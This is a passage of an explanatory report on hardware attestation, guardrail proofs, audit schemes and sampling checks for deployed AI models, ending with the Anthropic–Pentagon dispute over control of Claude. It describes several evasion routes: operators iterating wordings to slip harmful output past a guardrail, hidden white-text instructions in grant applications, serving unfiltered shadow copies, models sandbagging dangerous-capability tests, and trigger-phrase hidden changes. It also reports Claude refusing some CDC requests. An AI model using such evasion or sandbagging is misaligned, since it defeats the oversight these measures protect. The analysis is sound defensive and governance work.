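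The reference software passes all 91 tests included in the release. The tests check the protocol's logic, including the rules for custody while a model runs, but skip the cryptographic verification of GPUs. Siddique calls them a self-test, not an independent certification. OPAQUE says it has also run the key exchange on an NVIDIA H100 and, separately, on AMD and Intel servers in the cloud. A developer would still need to test the machine it plans to use. Help Net Security points out that even on real hardware, a valid signature can't show whether an attacker has extracted the signing key.

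## How far attested hardware can be trusted when the customer owns it

### A defence designed for the cloud

Engineers designed today's TEEs mainly for cloud computing. A hospital that rents a server to analyse patient records, for example, might worry that an administrator will read the records through the hypervisor, or that an intruder will take over the cloud company's management software. TEEs are meant to block both of these software attacks. A dishonest technician could also open the server, but would first have to get past the company's locks, cameras and other staff. The company itself would lose business if customers heard of such an attack.

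When a developer sends an encrypted model to a customer, the customer has the physical control over the hardware that a cloud company would otherwise have. It owns the building, employs the guards and can take a server apart without having to justify it to anyone. It may also have a motive to escape the usage limit.

NVIDIA's design assumes that an attacker may have some physical access to the hardware. According to *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified*, the attacker may capture traffic between the processor and the GPU, try to replace firmware, or pull the GPU out. The design doesn't cover an attacker who opens the chip package to reach the memory inside, which the designers considered impractical, so the H100 protects that memory with access controls but doesn't encrypt it. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) describes memory encryption as an improvement in the newer Blackwell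 generation, but the paper includes no tests of it because no cloud company offered those chips in confidential mode at the time.

### What CENSUS could verify from outside

CENSUS's *Challenging the Boundaries of Confidential Computing for AI* (2025) reports the security company's evaluation of early-access machines with Intel processors and NVIDIA H100 GPUs, which it rented from Google Cloud. CENSUS wanted to know whether a remote client could verify both chips as one system. Intel's service for combined attestation didn't work on Google Cloud at the time, so CENSUS linked the two checks itself. The Intel report contained a hash of the virtual machine's certificate, which tied the report to that machine. The client then opened an encrypted connection, confirmed that the other end used the same certificate, and received NVIDIA's token for the GPU over that connection.

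This procedure worked. CENSUS also used published source code to rebuild the Intel program that signs the reports, and its build had the same hash as Intel's copy. CENSUS built the operating-system image itself and used it to predict some of the virtual machine's measurements.

Other parts could not be checked this way. Google supplied a signed copy of the firmware that starts the virtual machine and a tool for checking its measurement, but not the source code. Intel had no official method for rebuilding its TDX module, the software that isolates virtual machines from the host. A verifier could confirm that a machine ran the versions Google and Intel had named, but had to trust the companies about what those versions did.

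CENSUS also found that Intel has access to the private key that certifies each processor's attestation key. Intel could therefore sign a tampered report with a valid certificate chain, though CENSUS considers this unlikely. CENSUS warns clients to compare any token from Intel's appraisal service with the original report. A bug it reported to Intel showed why this comparison matters.

The GPU's report covers its firmware but not the driver that loads it, and a malicious driver could interfere with the encryption between the GPU and the processor. The processor's attestation therefore has to cover the driver, as it does when the driver is part of a measured image. CENSUS ran its tests as a tenant on Google's machines, so they don't show what the owner of the hardware could do.

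### What researchers could learn about NVIDIA's design

NVIDIA publishes the source code for part of its driver but keeps most of the confidential-computing system closed. For *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified*, researchers at IBM and Ohio State University modified the open part to record how it communicates with an H100, then compared the records with NVIDIA's patents and talks. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026) published a peer-reviewed version, *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*.

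The researchers confirmed that confidential mode hides most of the GPU's control registers from the host. In a scan of the whole register space, 7.94% of the fields returned a non-zero value in normal mode and 0.02% in confidential mode. NVIDIA doesn't document what all of the 1,042 fields that remain readable do, and the researchers asked it to explain why the host needs them.

The researchers also traced six routes that data takes between the processor and the GPU. On the route for management commands, NVIDIA encrypts the commands but not all the information about their queue, so the host can follow some of the activity and may be able to disturb the order of commands. On another route, the time a transfer takes suggests its size. Neither weakness exposes the weights. The slides for *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* conclude that NVIDIA's system secures bulk data but "not always the context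 around it".

Ordinary GPU programs send their code and data, including a model's weights, over the sixth route, which relies on closed software. Gu and colleagues saw this software fetch keys and call encryption functions, but couldn't establish whether it protects everything it should. They rate both the secrecy and the integrity of the route as unknown. This route matters most to a developer, which has to rely on NVIDIA's assurance that it is secure.

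The test machine also didn't support confidential mode across several GPUs, so the researchers couldn't examine the encrypted links between GPUs that newer systems have.

### How Intel and AMD responded to physical attacks

Researchers have used physical access to break attestation guarantees on current Intel and AMD servers. They told SecurityWeek that this also defeats NVIDIA's GPU attestation, which relies on the CPU's confidential virtual machine.

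Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) lists three recent generations of its Xeon server processors as affected and repeats that such attacks are out of scope. Responding to earlier research of the same kind, Intel noted that it had described the limits of its memory encryption in 2021 and said it did not plan to issue a CVE, the public identifier for a security flaw. AMD (2025) also called physical attacks out of scope and said it planned no mitigation.

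AMD treats software attacks differently from physical ones. AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* describes a flaw that an administrator could exploit without opening the machine, and AMD gave it a CVE and scheduled fixes. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* (2026) concerns an attack that needs physical access. AMD didn't consider that flaw its responsibility, but released new firmware anyway as an extra layer of defence. For its main server processors, the notice lists a status bit with each fix, which should let a verifier check that a machine has that fix.

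Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, objected that these products are supposed to withstand physical access. His objection is much stronger when the most likely attacker owns the server than when a cloud company guards it.

Intel advises anyone who relies on attestation to find out how well the machines are physically protected. A platform's owner can help by identifying which platform certificates are its own. A hospital, for example, can then confirm that its server is in a guarded data centre. But when the customer owns the hardware, the developer would confirm only that the server belongs to the customer it is worried about.

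### What one extracted key puts at risk

Intel and NVIDIA give each chip its own secret keys, so extracting one chip's key doesn't reveal another's. But anyone with the extracted key can sign any number of false reports about software on any computer, and each will appear to come from that chip. If the developer's verifier accepts reports from any genuine chip, one key may be enough to get the model onto many unprotected machines.

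Suppose a bank has 50 servers, the verifier accepts only those 50, and the bank extracts the keys from one of them. The bank can now impersonate only that server, but all 50 run the same model. If the bank uses a false report to obtain the decryption key, it can copy the readable weights to any number of computers and run them without a usage counter or a filter.

| What leaks or fails | What it affects | Possible repair |
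| --- | --- | --- |
| One chip's attestation key | Any report in that chip's name | Revoke the chip's certificate or remove it from the approved list |
| A version of the firmware | Every machine that runs it | Install a fix and withdraw approval for the old version |
| The chip maker's certifying key | Every chip certified with it | Issue new certificates for all of them |
| The weights | Any computer that can run them | None |

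### How vendors withdraw their trust

A verifier checks five certificates for each H100, from the GPU's own attestation certificate up to NVIDIA's root, and uses an online service to check whether NVIDIA has revoked any of them. It gets the approved measurements for the GPU's driver and firmware from a second service and compares them with those in the GPU's attestation report. NVIDIA runs both services, as well as the one that appraises reports. Intel publishes revocation lists and information about outdated firmware for its processors.

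The vendor can exclude one chip by revoking that chip's certificate. Revoking a certificate higher in the chain excludes every chip below it. The vendor can also exclude old firmware by withdrawing approval of the firmware's measurements, and machines running it then have to update before they can pass attestation.

An update can also replace a leaked attestation key, because an H100 derives that key from a permanent secret in the chip and the measurements of certain firmware. If the permanent secret itself has leaked, the vendor has to exclude the chip for good.

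The vendor has to learn which chip is compromised before it can revoke it. A company that extracts a key from its own server has no reason to tell the vendor, and the false attestations look genuine. The vendor can't reasonably revoke every chip vulnerable to the same attack, because that would also cut off honest customers.

Hardware can fail attestation even if nobody has tampered with it. NVIDIA warned that genuine Hopper GPUs could fail after a legitimate repair that permanently switched off faulty memory channels. The repair changed the measurements, and older drivers didn't recognise the new values. A developer that treated every failure as tampering would have penalised customers whose GPUs had only been repaired.

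Revocation also depends on an outside key service that can withhold the decryption key at the next startup. CENSUS describes an alternative in which a virtual machine seals the key to its own virtual TPM and restarts without contacting an outside service. This suits an isolated site, but nobody outside can then revoke the key.

Revocation doesn't help once the operator has a readable copy of the weights. An operator that has only been cheating on a token allowance stops gaining when the developer cuts it off, but one with the weights can keep using the model for as long as it is useful. The developer can refuse to supply the next model, and the commercial loss shrinks as newer models overtake the stolen one. But a model that can help someone design a weapon will still be able to do so years later.

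### Which attackers physical safeguards deter

Gloria Z (2026) considers physical safeguards in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, written during a fellowship at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks from AI. The assessment doesn't necessarily reflect MIRI's view. Gloria Z thinks cameras and locked cages help deter physical attacks in normal circumstances, such as when a data-centre employee turns dishonest. They would not stop the customer, because it has the keys to the cages and can switch off the cameras.

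The developer could send inspectors to look for opened machines. If a company has N servers and has opened one, an inspector who examines k of them at random finds it with probability k/N. With 50 servers, examining 5 gives a 10% chance of finding it, and examining 45 gives a 90% chance. Sampling works well against a company that cheats on thousands of requests, but a company can leak a model by opening just one server. The inspector may also arrive months after the leak.

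Tamper-evident enclosures, such as sealed cases, make each inspection quicker, so an inspector can check all 50 servers. The parties need rules for repairs, which also break seals, and for servers that the customer says it has scrapped. A seal only shows that someone opened the case. An enclosure that erased its keys when opened would protect the model without an inspector, and designers of future AI chips have proposed similar protection.

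The developer can also supply only customers it knows, and keep a list of their machines. A bank with a reputation to protect and a compliance department is less likely to attack its own servers than an anonymous buyer is. But vetting the bank doesn't cover every employee, and the bank may later get new owners.

A contract adds a penalty for cheating. As with the deposits from companies that host fingerprinted models, the expected penalty has to exceed what the customer saves by cheating. This can work against a company with assets a court can seize.

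The table estimates how well these measures would deter four kinds of attacker.

| Attacker | Cages and cameras | Inspections and seals | Vetting and contracts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dishonest employee | Well, if the employer cooperates | Partly | Poorly |
| Company that wants to avoid fees | Poorly | Well, if the penalty is high enough | Well |
| Company that wants the weights | Poorly | Partly, since discovery comes too late | Partly, if vetting exposes its motives |
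| Foreign state | Poorly | Poorly, if it can refuse entry | Poorly |

These measures are therefore most useful for commercial limits, where the developer mainly wants to be paid, and least useful for a model so dangerous that a single leak would be unacceptable.

### MIRI fellow's assessment of TEEs for monitoring

Gloria Z mainly examines whether governments could use TEEs to monitor compliance with an AI agreement, and is hopeful about the basic method. Companies including Apple, Google and WhatsApp already use TEEs to show users that the company can't read their data. An auditor could use the same kind of evidence to check that every request passes through access controls, filters and logs, without reading the requests.

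Under an international treaty, however, the attacker would be a state, which is much stronger. A state may have access to the data centres, influence over chip makers and a large intelligence service. Gloria Z expects that such an attacker could extract keys comparatively easily, and considers the present protection inadequate.

Another problem is that attestation covers one virtual machine, not the whole data centre. The operator can report one compliant virtual machine and start a second with a different model and no monitoring. Suppose an operator hides 1% of a data centre with 10,000 GPUs, each performing 10^15 operations per second. At 10^17 operations per second, the hidden part would take about 116 days to reach 10^24 operations, the strict threshold in a treaty that MIRI has proposed.

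This gap matters less to a developer that wants to protect one encrypted model, because an unapproved virtual machine doesn't get the key. But a government that wants to limit all AI development also needs to know about the hidden work. Gloria Z suggests measuring power use and network traffic, sending machines random challenges, and repeating a sample of the declared work to check the results. The assessment treats most security flaws in TEEs as fixable with enough testing, but finds no settled way to tightly limit undeclared computing.

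### The chip maker as a party everyone must trust

Gloria Z's biggest open question is who creates and certifies the chips' keys. As CENSUS found with Intel, whoever certifies the keys can also vouch for false reports. The developer has to trust the chip maker not to help the customer, and the customer has to trust it not to help the developer or a government.

Using a processor and a GPU from different companies doesn't reduce the dependence on either company. The two chips attest to different things, so a failure at either company can be enough to expose the model. Reducing that dependence would require two companies to attest to the same fact.

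Foreign governments have a particular reason to worry, since Intel, AMD and NVIDIA are all American. A foreign defence ministry that runs an American model on its own servers may fear that the US government could pressure a chip maker to certify false evidence. The ministry also depends on the chip maker to keep the model available. If NVIDIA revoked the certificates of the ministry's GPUs, perhaps under a government order, the GPUs would fail their next online check and the key service would withhold the weights.

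The American developer has the opposite worry, because the ministry has the servers, skilled engineers and possibly legal immunity. The developer therefore can't rely on hardware whose security guarantees don't cover physical attacks. Each side would want stronger guarantees than chip makers now offer. Gloria Z thinks countries would probably not accept a treaty that relied only on chip makers from one country.

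One long-term remedy is to publish the designs of security chips so that experts from any country can examine them. Projects such as OpenTitan and Caliptra already do this, and some commercial products include open designs. Another remedy is to base a chip's identity on tiny physical differences from manufacturing instead of a key the manufacturer installs. But factories and supply chains are still hard to inspect, so a government that has approved a published design also needs a way to confirm that the chips it receives match it.

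## Proving that a safety filter is running

If the hardware is secure, a developer can use attestation to check that an operator is running a guardrail, which is software that screens a model's inputs or outputs against a policy. The operator may want to switch the guardrail off because it slows down answers, costs money to run and sometimes blocks honest users.

*Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) presents a way for an operator to prove that it left the guardrail on. In the paper's example, an operator deploys an AI agent, a system that plans and uses tools on its own, and lets the public talk to it on a messaging service. The operator advertises a guardrail, but users can't see whether it is running. The operator doesn't want to publish the agent because the agent's instructions are a trade secret.

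### From the guardrail's code to a signed answer

1. The operator takes a public wrapper program, which includes the guardrail's code and settings, and packs it into an image with a small Linux system.
2. It starts the image in an AWS Nitro Enclave, a TEE in Amazon's cloud. The enclave hashes the image as it loads, which gives the measurement m.
3. The operator then loads its private agent. Because this happens after the measurement, m reveals nothing about the agent.
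4. A user sends a question x. The agent can reach a language model only through a proxy in the wrapper, which applies the guardrail to inputs, tool calls and outputs.
5. The agent produces an answer r. The wrapper computes `d = H(x, r)`, a hash of the question and answer together, and the enclave's attestation service signs m and d.
6. The user receives the answer with the signed document and checks three things. The signature must lead back to Amazon, m must match the hash of the public wrapper, and d must match the question and answer on the user's screen.

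Anyone can read the wrapper's code and confirm that it returns no answer without running the guardrail. Users can do this offline, without an auditor.

Jin and colleagues also put an agent on Telegram, a messaging app. In their example, a user asks whether to put $20,000 of savings into a newly launched crypto token and requests proof with the answer. The agent advises against it and supplies a signed document. This version signs the answer but not the question, so a dishonest operator could present a signed "No" from one conversation as the reply to a different question.

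### Added delay and cost

The tests used OpenClaw, an open-source agent, with OpenAI's GPT-5.1 as its model. The two guardrails were Llama Guard 3, a Meta model that classifies messages as safe or unsafe, and Loki, which extracts factual claims from an answer and checks them through web searches.

| Task | Ordinary server | Enclave | Increase |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Safety check with Llama Guard 3 | 0.42 s | 0.55 s | 30% |
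| Writing the answer in the safety test | 2.05 s | 2.83 s | 38% |
| Fact check with Loki | 15.96 s | 20.41 s | 28% |
| Writing the answer in the fact-checking test | 1.93 s | 2.41 s | 25% |

Signing an answer takes another tenth of a second, and the user's check takes 5 milliseconds. Jin and colleagues put the average increase at 34%, which they consider acceptable for a chatbot. The fact check causes a much longer wait than the enclave does.

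The enclave needs a larger server because the whole wrapper has to fit in memory. The larger server costs $0.192 an hour instead of $0.0104, or about $140 a month instead of $8, before any charges for the models. A hobbyist might object to the extra cost, but a company probably wouldn't.

The researchers also simulated three kinds of attack. They changed a line of the guardrail's code 10 times, a byte of the signed document 100 times and the answer 100 times. The user's check caught every change.

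The enclave didn't contain any of the language models, though. The wrapper sent its requests, including those for Llama Guard, to outside services. The evidence therefore shows that the approved code requested a safety verdict from an outside service. It can also show that the code contacted the genuine service, but the user still has to trust that service to run the model it advertises.

### Why a working filter doesn't make the answer safe

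Jin and colleagues warn against interpreting or advertising their proof as proof of safety, and their own accuracy figures support the warning. On a public set of chatbot conversations, Llama Guard 3 caught 54% of the unsafe examples and wrongly flagged 11% of the safe ones.

Suppose an agent handles 1,000 messages, 50 of them unsafe, and the filter performs as it did in the test. It catches 27 of the unsafe messages, misses 23, and blocks about 104 of the 950 safe ones. The operator can supply a valid proof with the agent's answer to every message that gets through, including the 23 unsafe ones.

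Loki made different mistakes. It caught 81% of the false statements but accepted only 61% of the true ones. A user who sees proof that a fact check ran could easily assume the check is more accurate than that.

A dishonest operator can also get harmful answers past the guardrail deliberately. Since the guardrail is open source, the operator can run its own copy and try different wordings until a harmful answer gets through. It can then put the wording that worked into the agent's private instructions, which users can't see and the enclave doesn't measure. Jin and colleagues give the example of a financial news agent that gets false advice past its guardrail and still presents a genuine proof. The proof may make the harm worse by giving users a reason to believe the advice.

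The private agent could also attack the wrapper. If the agent can run commands inside the enclave, it may be able to bypass the guardrail without changing m. Jin and colleagues suggest accepting only text instructions from the operator, not executable code. They also want users to insist on guardrails that researchers have tested and recommended, since few users will judge a filter's quality for themselves.

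The input can cause the same problem as the operator's instructions. Bicakci (2026), in *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*, proposes attestation for a public agency that uses a language model to help score grant applications. An applicant might hide an instruction to give full marks in white text on a white page. If the model follows it, every hash is still correct, because the agency used the right model and scoring rules on the unaltered application. Bicakci's design screens documents for hidden instructions and records what it finds, but Bicakci treats such instructions as an unsolved problem.

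### Making the proof a condition of access

In Proof-of-Guardrail, the user gets the answer and the evidence together and decides whether to believe the answer. An operator that has switched off the guardrail loses at most that user's trust. A developer that wants to enforce a guardrail has to check before the model answers, and refuse if the check fails. That requires several changes:

- The developer becomes the verifier. It keeps a list of approved wrappers and sends a fresh nonce with each check.
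- The developer gives the model's access credential, or the key to its encrypted weights, only to the enclave.
- The guardrail's own model moves into the measured image or onto a server that the developer trusts.
- The wrapper refuses to answer if the guardrail crashes or takes too long. Otherwise, the operator could disable the guardrail by cutting its connection.
- The developer checks at startup and at each renewal of a lease, and doesn't need a signed document for every answer.

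The last change also protects privacy. A hash hides a long document well, but someone who suspects that the answer was "yes" or "no" can hash each with a likely question and compare the results with the original hash. A developer that only wants to know whether the guardrail is on does not need these hashes.

The developer also doesn't have to publish the guardrail, because it can compute the approved measurement itself. Keeping the guardrail private makes it harder for the operator to practise getting past it on a copy, though the operator can still learn from what the running system blocks. But it would also prevent the operator's customers from checking the guardrail themselves.

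The usefulness of such proof depends on where the model runs. A developer that hosts the model can screen requests on its own servers, so it needs proof only for checks at the operator's end, such as those on the agent's tool calls. If the weights are on the operator's servers, the setup is much like NVIDIA's design with a filter in the image and has the same weaknesses.

### Attestable Audits

A developer or regulator could run a safety test on the model instead of checking its filter. The model's owner may not want to hand over the weights, and the auditor may not want to reveal the questions, because the owner could train the model to pass. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to run the test inside a TEE, so that neither side has to reveal these to the other.

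The owner and the auditor each verify the TEE and send it their encrypted material. The TEE runs the test and releases only a total score. It then signs a statement tying the score to the hashes of the model, the test code and the test data, and publishes that statement in a public log. Neither side sees the other's secrets, and the owner can't later claim the score for a different model.

After the test, a new TEE fetches the published result and loads the model only if its hash matches. Each answer a user gets comes with a signed statement linking it to the question, the model and the model's score.

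Schnabl and colleagues tested a compressed version of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model, also in AWS Nitro Enclaves. The enclaves had no GPU, so the model was extremely slow.

| Setup | Tokens per second | Cost of 100,000 tokens |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Enclave | 1.84 | $5.80 |
| Ordinary processor with the same number of cores | 2.04 | $2.61 |
| Ordinary GPU | 202 | $0.12 |

At the paper's own prices, the enclave costs about 48 times as much as the GPU. The overhead it reports, 21.7 times the cost of a GPU, fits the ordinary processor instead. A test of a million tokens would cost only $58 but take more than six days. That speed, fewer than two tokens a second, might be tolerable for an occasional audit, but hardly anyone would use a chatbot that slow.

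One estimate is that the overhead would be about five times with a GPU that supports confidential computing. NVIDIA's tests of its newer GPUs found performance losses of a few per cent, which suggests that the overhead could be much lower.

The TEE can prove that the compressed model came from the full-precision one, but not that the two behave alike. On a test of general knowledge, the compressed model scored 51.4% and the full-precision model 58.9%, although other settings also differed. If a company audits the compressed model but serves the full-precision one, the audit score only approximates the score of the model being served.

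The score also depends on the test. A model can do well on 500 questions and fail on the next one, or deliberately underperform on tests for dangerous abilities. An audit of the weights alone gives no information about the instructions, tools and filters that a company adds later.

### Checking samples of the computation

Both of these designs run all the protected work inside a TEE, which is difficult for models too large to fit. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes AFTUNE, which lets a provider work on ordinary GPUs and checks samples of the work afterwards. AFTUNE covers both fine-tuning (further training on a customer's data) and the answers the model then gives.

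A neural network processes data in layers, and each layer's output is the next layer's input. AFTUNE divides the layers into blocks and records the data that passes between blocks. The provider hashes these records during the computation and sends the hashes to the customer. Later, the customer picks some blocks at random. A TEE on the provider's side loads each block, checks that the stored data matches the earlier hashes, and repeats the calculation. The customer learns whether the results agree but never sees the weights.

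The provider has to commit to the hashes before it knows which blocks the customer will choose. If it tampers with k blocks and the customer checks a fraction π of all blocks, the chance of catching it is about

`1 − (1 − π)^k`

If 100 of 1,000 blocks are false, checking 10 gives about a 65% chance of finding a false one. Large frauds are therefore easy to catch. If a provider skips half the training steps, a 5% sample exposes it 99.3% of the time. Small changes are much harder to catch. When the provider altered 10% of the parameters at a single step, the customer had to check half of all blocks for a 50% chance of noticing.

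AFTUNE increased the training time of two language models by 11% to 36%, depending on block size. For the smaller model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, the records took up at least 131 GB for every 2,048 training examples. Answers took 4% to 15% longer, and each answer needed at most a few megabytes of storage.

Suppose a provider secretly uses a cheaper model for 1% of requests. A customer who checks one block from each of 300 random requests has a 95% chance of catching the substitution. Each check takes 12.5 seconds for Llama with blocks of four layers, so all 300 take about an hour.

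The checks have to allow for small rounding differences between the GPU and the TEE, so an attacker's changes can go undetected if they are small enough. Jin, Zhang and colleagues found that with bfloat16, a common 16-bit number format, some harmful changes to the model's internal data were no larger than ordinary rounding errors. They recommend using at least 32-bit numbers for checking answers. These take twice the memory, and since bfloat16 was the default in their experiments, the overheads above may not account for this.

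AFTUNE is much less useful to a developer who doubts an operator than to a customer who doubts a cloud provider. The main computation runs on ordinary GPUs, where the operator can read the weights, so the developer would no longer have a key to withhold. AFTUNE also checks the model's calculations but not the surrounding software, so an operator could remove a separate filter without causing a mismatch.

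### The copy that nobody checks

Suppose an operator handles a million requests a month. It sends 990,000 through an enclave with a guardrail, and every proof is valid. It sends the other 10,000 to a second copy of the model that has no guardrail, for customers who pay extra. Those customers don't ask for proof and have no reason to complain. An inspector who examines all 990,000 answers will find nothing wrong.

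None of the three designs can rule this out, because each applies only to the computation that the operator submits for checking. Proof-of-Guardrail covers answers that come with a signed document. Attestable Audits covers models loaded into its TEE. AFTUNE covers requests for which the provider sends hashes, so the customer can't sample a request that the provider never reported.

The developer can prevent the operator from running a second, unfiltered copy by keeping the weights encrypted and giving the key only to approved software images. With a hosted model, the developer has to withdraw all of the operator's ordinary credentials, because the operator could use any one of them to build an agent without a guardrail. Neither method works with a model that anyone can download.

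A related problem is confirming that the tested model is the one that serves the public. Attestable Audits comes closest to solving it, because a user who goes through the TEE and checks the signed statement knows which model answered. But a regulator who has only the published score can't tell whether the company's main website runs the tested model or another one on other machines. AFTUNE can tie an answer to particular weights, but only if the customer later checks that answer. Proof-of-Guardrail doesn't identify the model when an outside service supplies it. In its experiments, users had to trust OpenAI's claim that GPT-5.1 wrote the answers.

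### What cloud services let outsiders verify

The big AI services all filter what their models produce, but they give outsiders almost no way to confirm this. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), a taxonomy of ways to govern AI models in use, compares four providers' documentation as of 22 May. The table summarises its findings on verification.

| Service | What it offers | What is missing |
| --- | --- | --- |
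| Google Vertex AI | Google separately rents out confidential virtual machines and has an attestation service | Attestation for answers from Gemini through the Vertex AI interface |
| AWS Bedrock | Amazon separately offers Nitro Enclaves | Attestation for answers from models on Bedrock |
| Anthropic | Signatures on the model's reasoning, which Anthropic checks when a customer sends it back | A signature that outsiders can use to verify a whole answer |
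| OpenAI | A free service that classifies harmful content | Any documented confidential computing for its models |

A company can rent the parts and build its own proof that a safety filter is running, as Jin and Duan's team did at Amazon, but it can't get that proof from a provider's ready-made model service. None of the four providers signs safety test results in a way that outsiders can verify. Ansari blames the providers' product decisions rather than missing technology, and estimates that they could offer attested answers within two to three years if a regulator required it.

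The table slightly simplifies Anthropic's position. Anthropic has published a technical approach to confidential inference, which Bicakci cites. Ansari found no such feature in the product documentation, probably because the published research isn't a service that customers can use.

The taxonomy leaves out Microsoft's Azure, which has gone slightly further. Microsoft lists confidential inferencing for OpenAI's Whisper model, with encrypted prompts and protection for the user's identity. Microsoft showed this as a preview at its Ignite conference in 2024, and Azure's chief technology officer, Russinovich, still marked it as a preview in *Attested, Transparent, Sovereign* (2026). Whisper turns speech into text, so the service doesn't help anyone who wants to verify a chatbot's filter.

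There is also no agreed format for the evidence. Tsyrulnikov (2026), in *Attested Inference Receipt (AIR)*, proposes a signed receipt for each answer, containing the model's identity and hashes of the input and output. This is one person's draft and hasn't been adopted as a standard. Under the draft, a receipt establishes that the answer came from a trusted execution environment (TEE) only once a verifier has also checked the hardware's attestation.

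Some smaller companies already sell attested answers, but the attestation can guarantee little if nobody reads the approved software. *Is private inference real yet?*, an independent review, examined one such service in May 2026 and found that its measured startup script let the operator log in to the machine. The review concluded that no check on the customer's side could close this back door.

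## The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over remote control of Claude

In 2026, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, sued the US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War. The Pentagon had excluded Anthropic as a security risk, partly because it believed the company could disable or alter Claude during military operations. Anthropic answered that it couldn't reach Claude on classified networks, even to enforce its own usage limits.

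### How a contract dispute became an argument about control

Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California recounts the background in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). From March 2025, the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a group of models for national-security customers, through the platforms of Anthropic's partners. The usage policy for this work was looser than the commercial one, permitting offensive cyber operations, for example, but it always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

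In autumn 2025, the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every restriction on Claude and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. It considered Claude too unreliable for lethal autonomous warfare, and thought existing law did not address the surveillance that AI makes possible.

On February 24, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. It refused, and on February 27 President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products, giving the Pentagon and others up to six months to phase them out. The Pentagon then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two statutes. Anthropic had to challenge the designations in two courts, so there are two sets of rulings.

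### The evidence on each side

The government's technical case came from a four-page memo by Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering. He wrote that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during an operation if it felt someone had crossed its "redlines". The Pentagon would then, he wrote, be operating "a black box controlled by a hostile party".

Anthropic replied with declarations from its chief science officer and its head of public sector, Thiyagu Ramasamy. The table compares the main claims.

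| The Pentagon's concern | Evidence for it | Anthropic's answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic could switch off or alter Claude during an operation | Michael's memo, which names no technical means | It can't access, alter or shut down a deployed model |
| Claude could "drift" as Anthropic introduces new data | The memo | A deployed model is static, and changing it means training a whole new model to replace it |
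| Anthropic wanted to approve operations | Michael's account of a meeting in December 2025, where Anthropic reportedly said the Pentagon would have to call it for an exception to a redline | It accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions |
| Anthropic questioned the use of Claude in an operation | Michael's account of a remark by an unnamed Anthropic executive to a software vendor | Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection |
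| A new model could contain hidden changes | The general difficulty of seeing how an AI model works | The Pentagon and cloud providers test each model before deployment |

Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), filed with the appeals court in Washington, adds that the company can't operate any filters or monitoring systems on the Pentagon's deployed models or see how they are used, and that it can influence a model only before deployment. Axios' *Anthropic* summarised this as the company having no "kill switch".

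Anthropic's executives had an obvious interest in saying this, and no independent engineer appears to have checked it for the court. But the Pentagon knows its own networks and didn't contradict the executives. By the time of Judge Lin's ruling, the government no longer claimed to have evidence that Anthropic could interfere with a deployed model. The declarations are therefore fairly strong evidence about these networks, but they don't show that developers in general lack such access. Anthropic limited its claim to "existing arrangements".

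The government also cited a 2025 incident in which Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public-health agency. The CDC was using the commercial model, which has stricter safeguards than Claude Gov. Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to fix the problem. The incident shows that a model's built-in limits can obstruct a government user, but not that Anthropic interfered with a running system.

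A contractual veto can slow down an operation even without any technical means of enforcing it, which makes Michael's point about the telephone call stronger than it first appears. Suppose an officer wants to use Claude against an incoming swarm of drones in a way that the contract forbids unless Anthropic grants an exception. No software blocks this use until Anthropic approves it, so the officer could go ahead. But an officer who respects the contract has to find someone at Anthropic, explain a classified situation and wait for an answer.

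### From remote control to hidden changes

After the government stopped defending the claim about remote control, it argued instead that Anthropic could secretly change a model before delivering it, so that the model would reflect the company's moral and policy judgments.

This is harder to rule out. Ramasamy described how evaluators test each new model with prompts that resemble its real uses, then compare its behaviour with earlier results and with human responses. Anthropic doesn't run or supervise these tests. They should catch a model that has become generally worse or that refuses a common type of request.

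Tests are much less likely to catch a rare behaviour. If a model misbehaves on one prompt in a million, a test with 10,000 random prompts has about a 1% chance of finding the problem. A developer that wanted to hide a change could tie it to a phrase that testers would never think to type.

However, the same is true of any developer's model. Judge Lin noted that many suppliers of defence software could try to slip unwanted functions into an update, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than other "black box" models. That left the Pentagon's distrust of Anthropic in particular. Anthropic replied that a saboteur would have quietly signed the contract instead of arguing about it in public.

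### What still limits the Pentagon's use of Claude

The commercial version of Claude has three layers of protection. Anthropic trains the model to behave in certain ways, safeguards monitor for harmful activity and can sometimes intervene, and customers agree to a usage policy. On the Pentagon's networks, each layer is weaker or works differently.

Trained behaviour is the only one of the three that can stop a request without anyone's cooperation. It is part of the model's weights, so it works on an isolated network without Anthropic logging in. But Anthropic has to choose this behaviour before delivery, and it trained Claude Gov to handle classified material that the commercial model might refuse.

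A model also can't reliably tell whether a request violates a restriction. Suppose an analyst uploads 50,000 phone records and asks Claude to find groups of people who call one another. This may be permitted intelligence work if the people are foreign suspects, or mass surveillance if they are Americans who aren't suspected of anything. The records may not show which is the case, and the analyst can leave out the explanation or give a false one.

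The second layer is a monitor in Claude Gov that records a risk score for each prompt. It can't block the prompt or change the answer, and Anthropic can't see the scores. If an office at the Pentagon started using Claude to watch Americans, the monitor might record thousands of high scores without alerting the company.

The two disputed restrictions are in the usage policy, which Judge Lin called "a purely contractual limit". Anthropic would normally learn of a violation only if a partner, an official or a journalist told it. Anthropic could then complain, sue or end the relationship.

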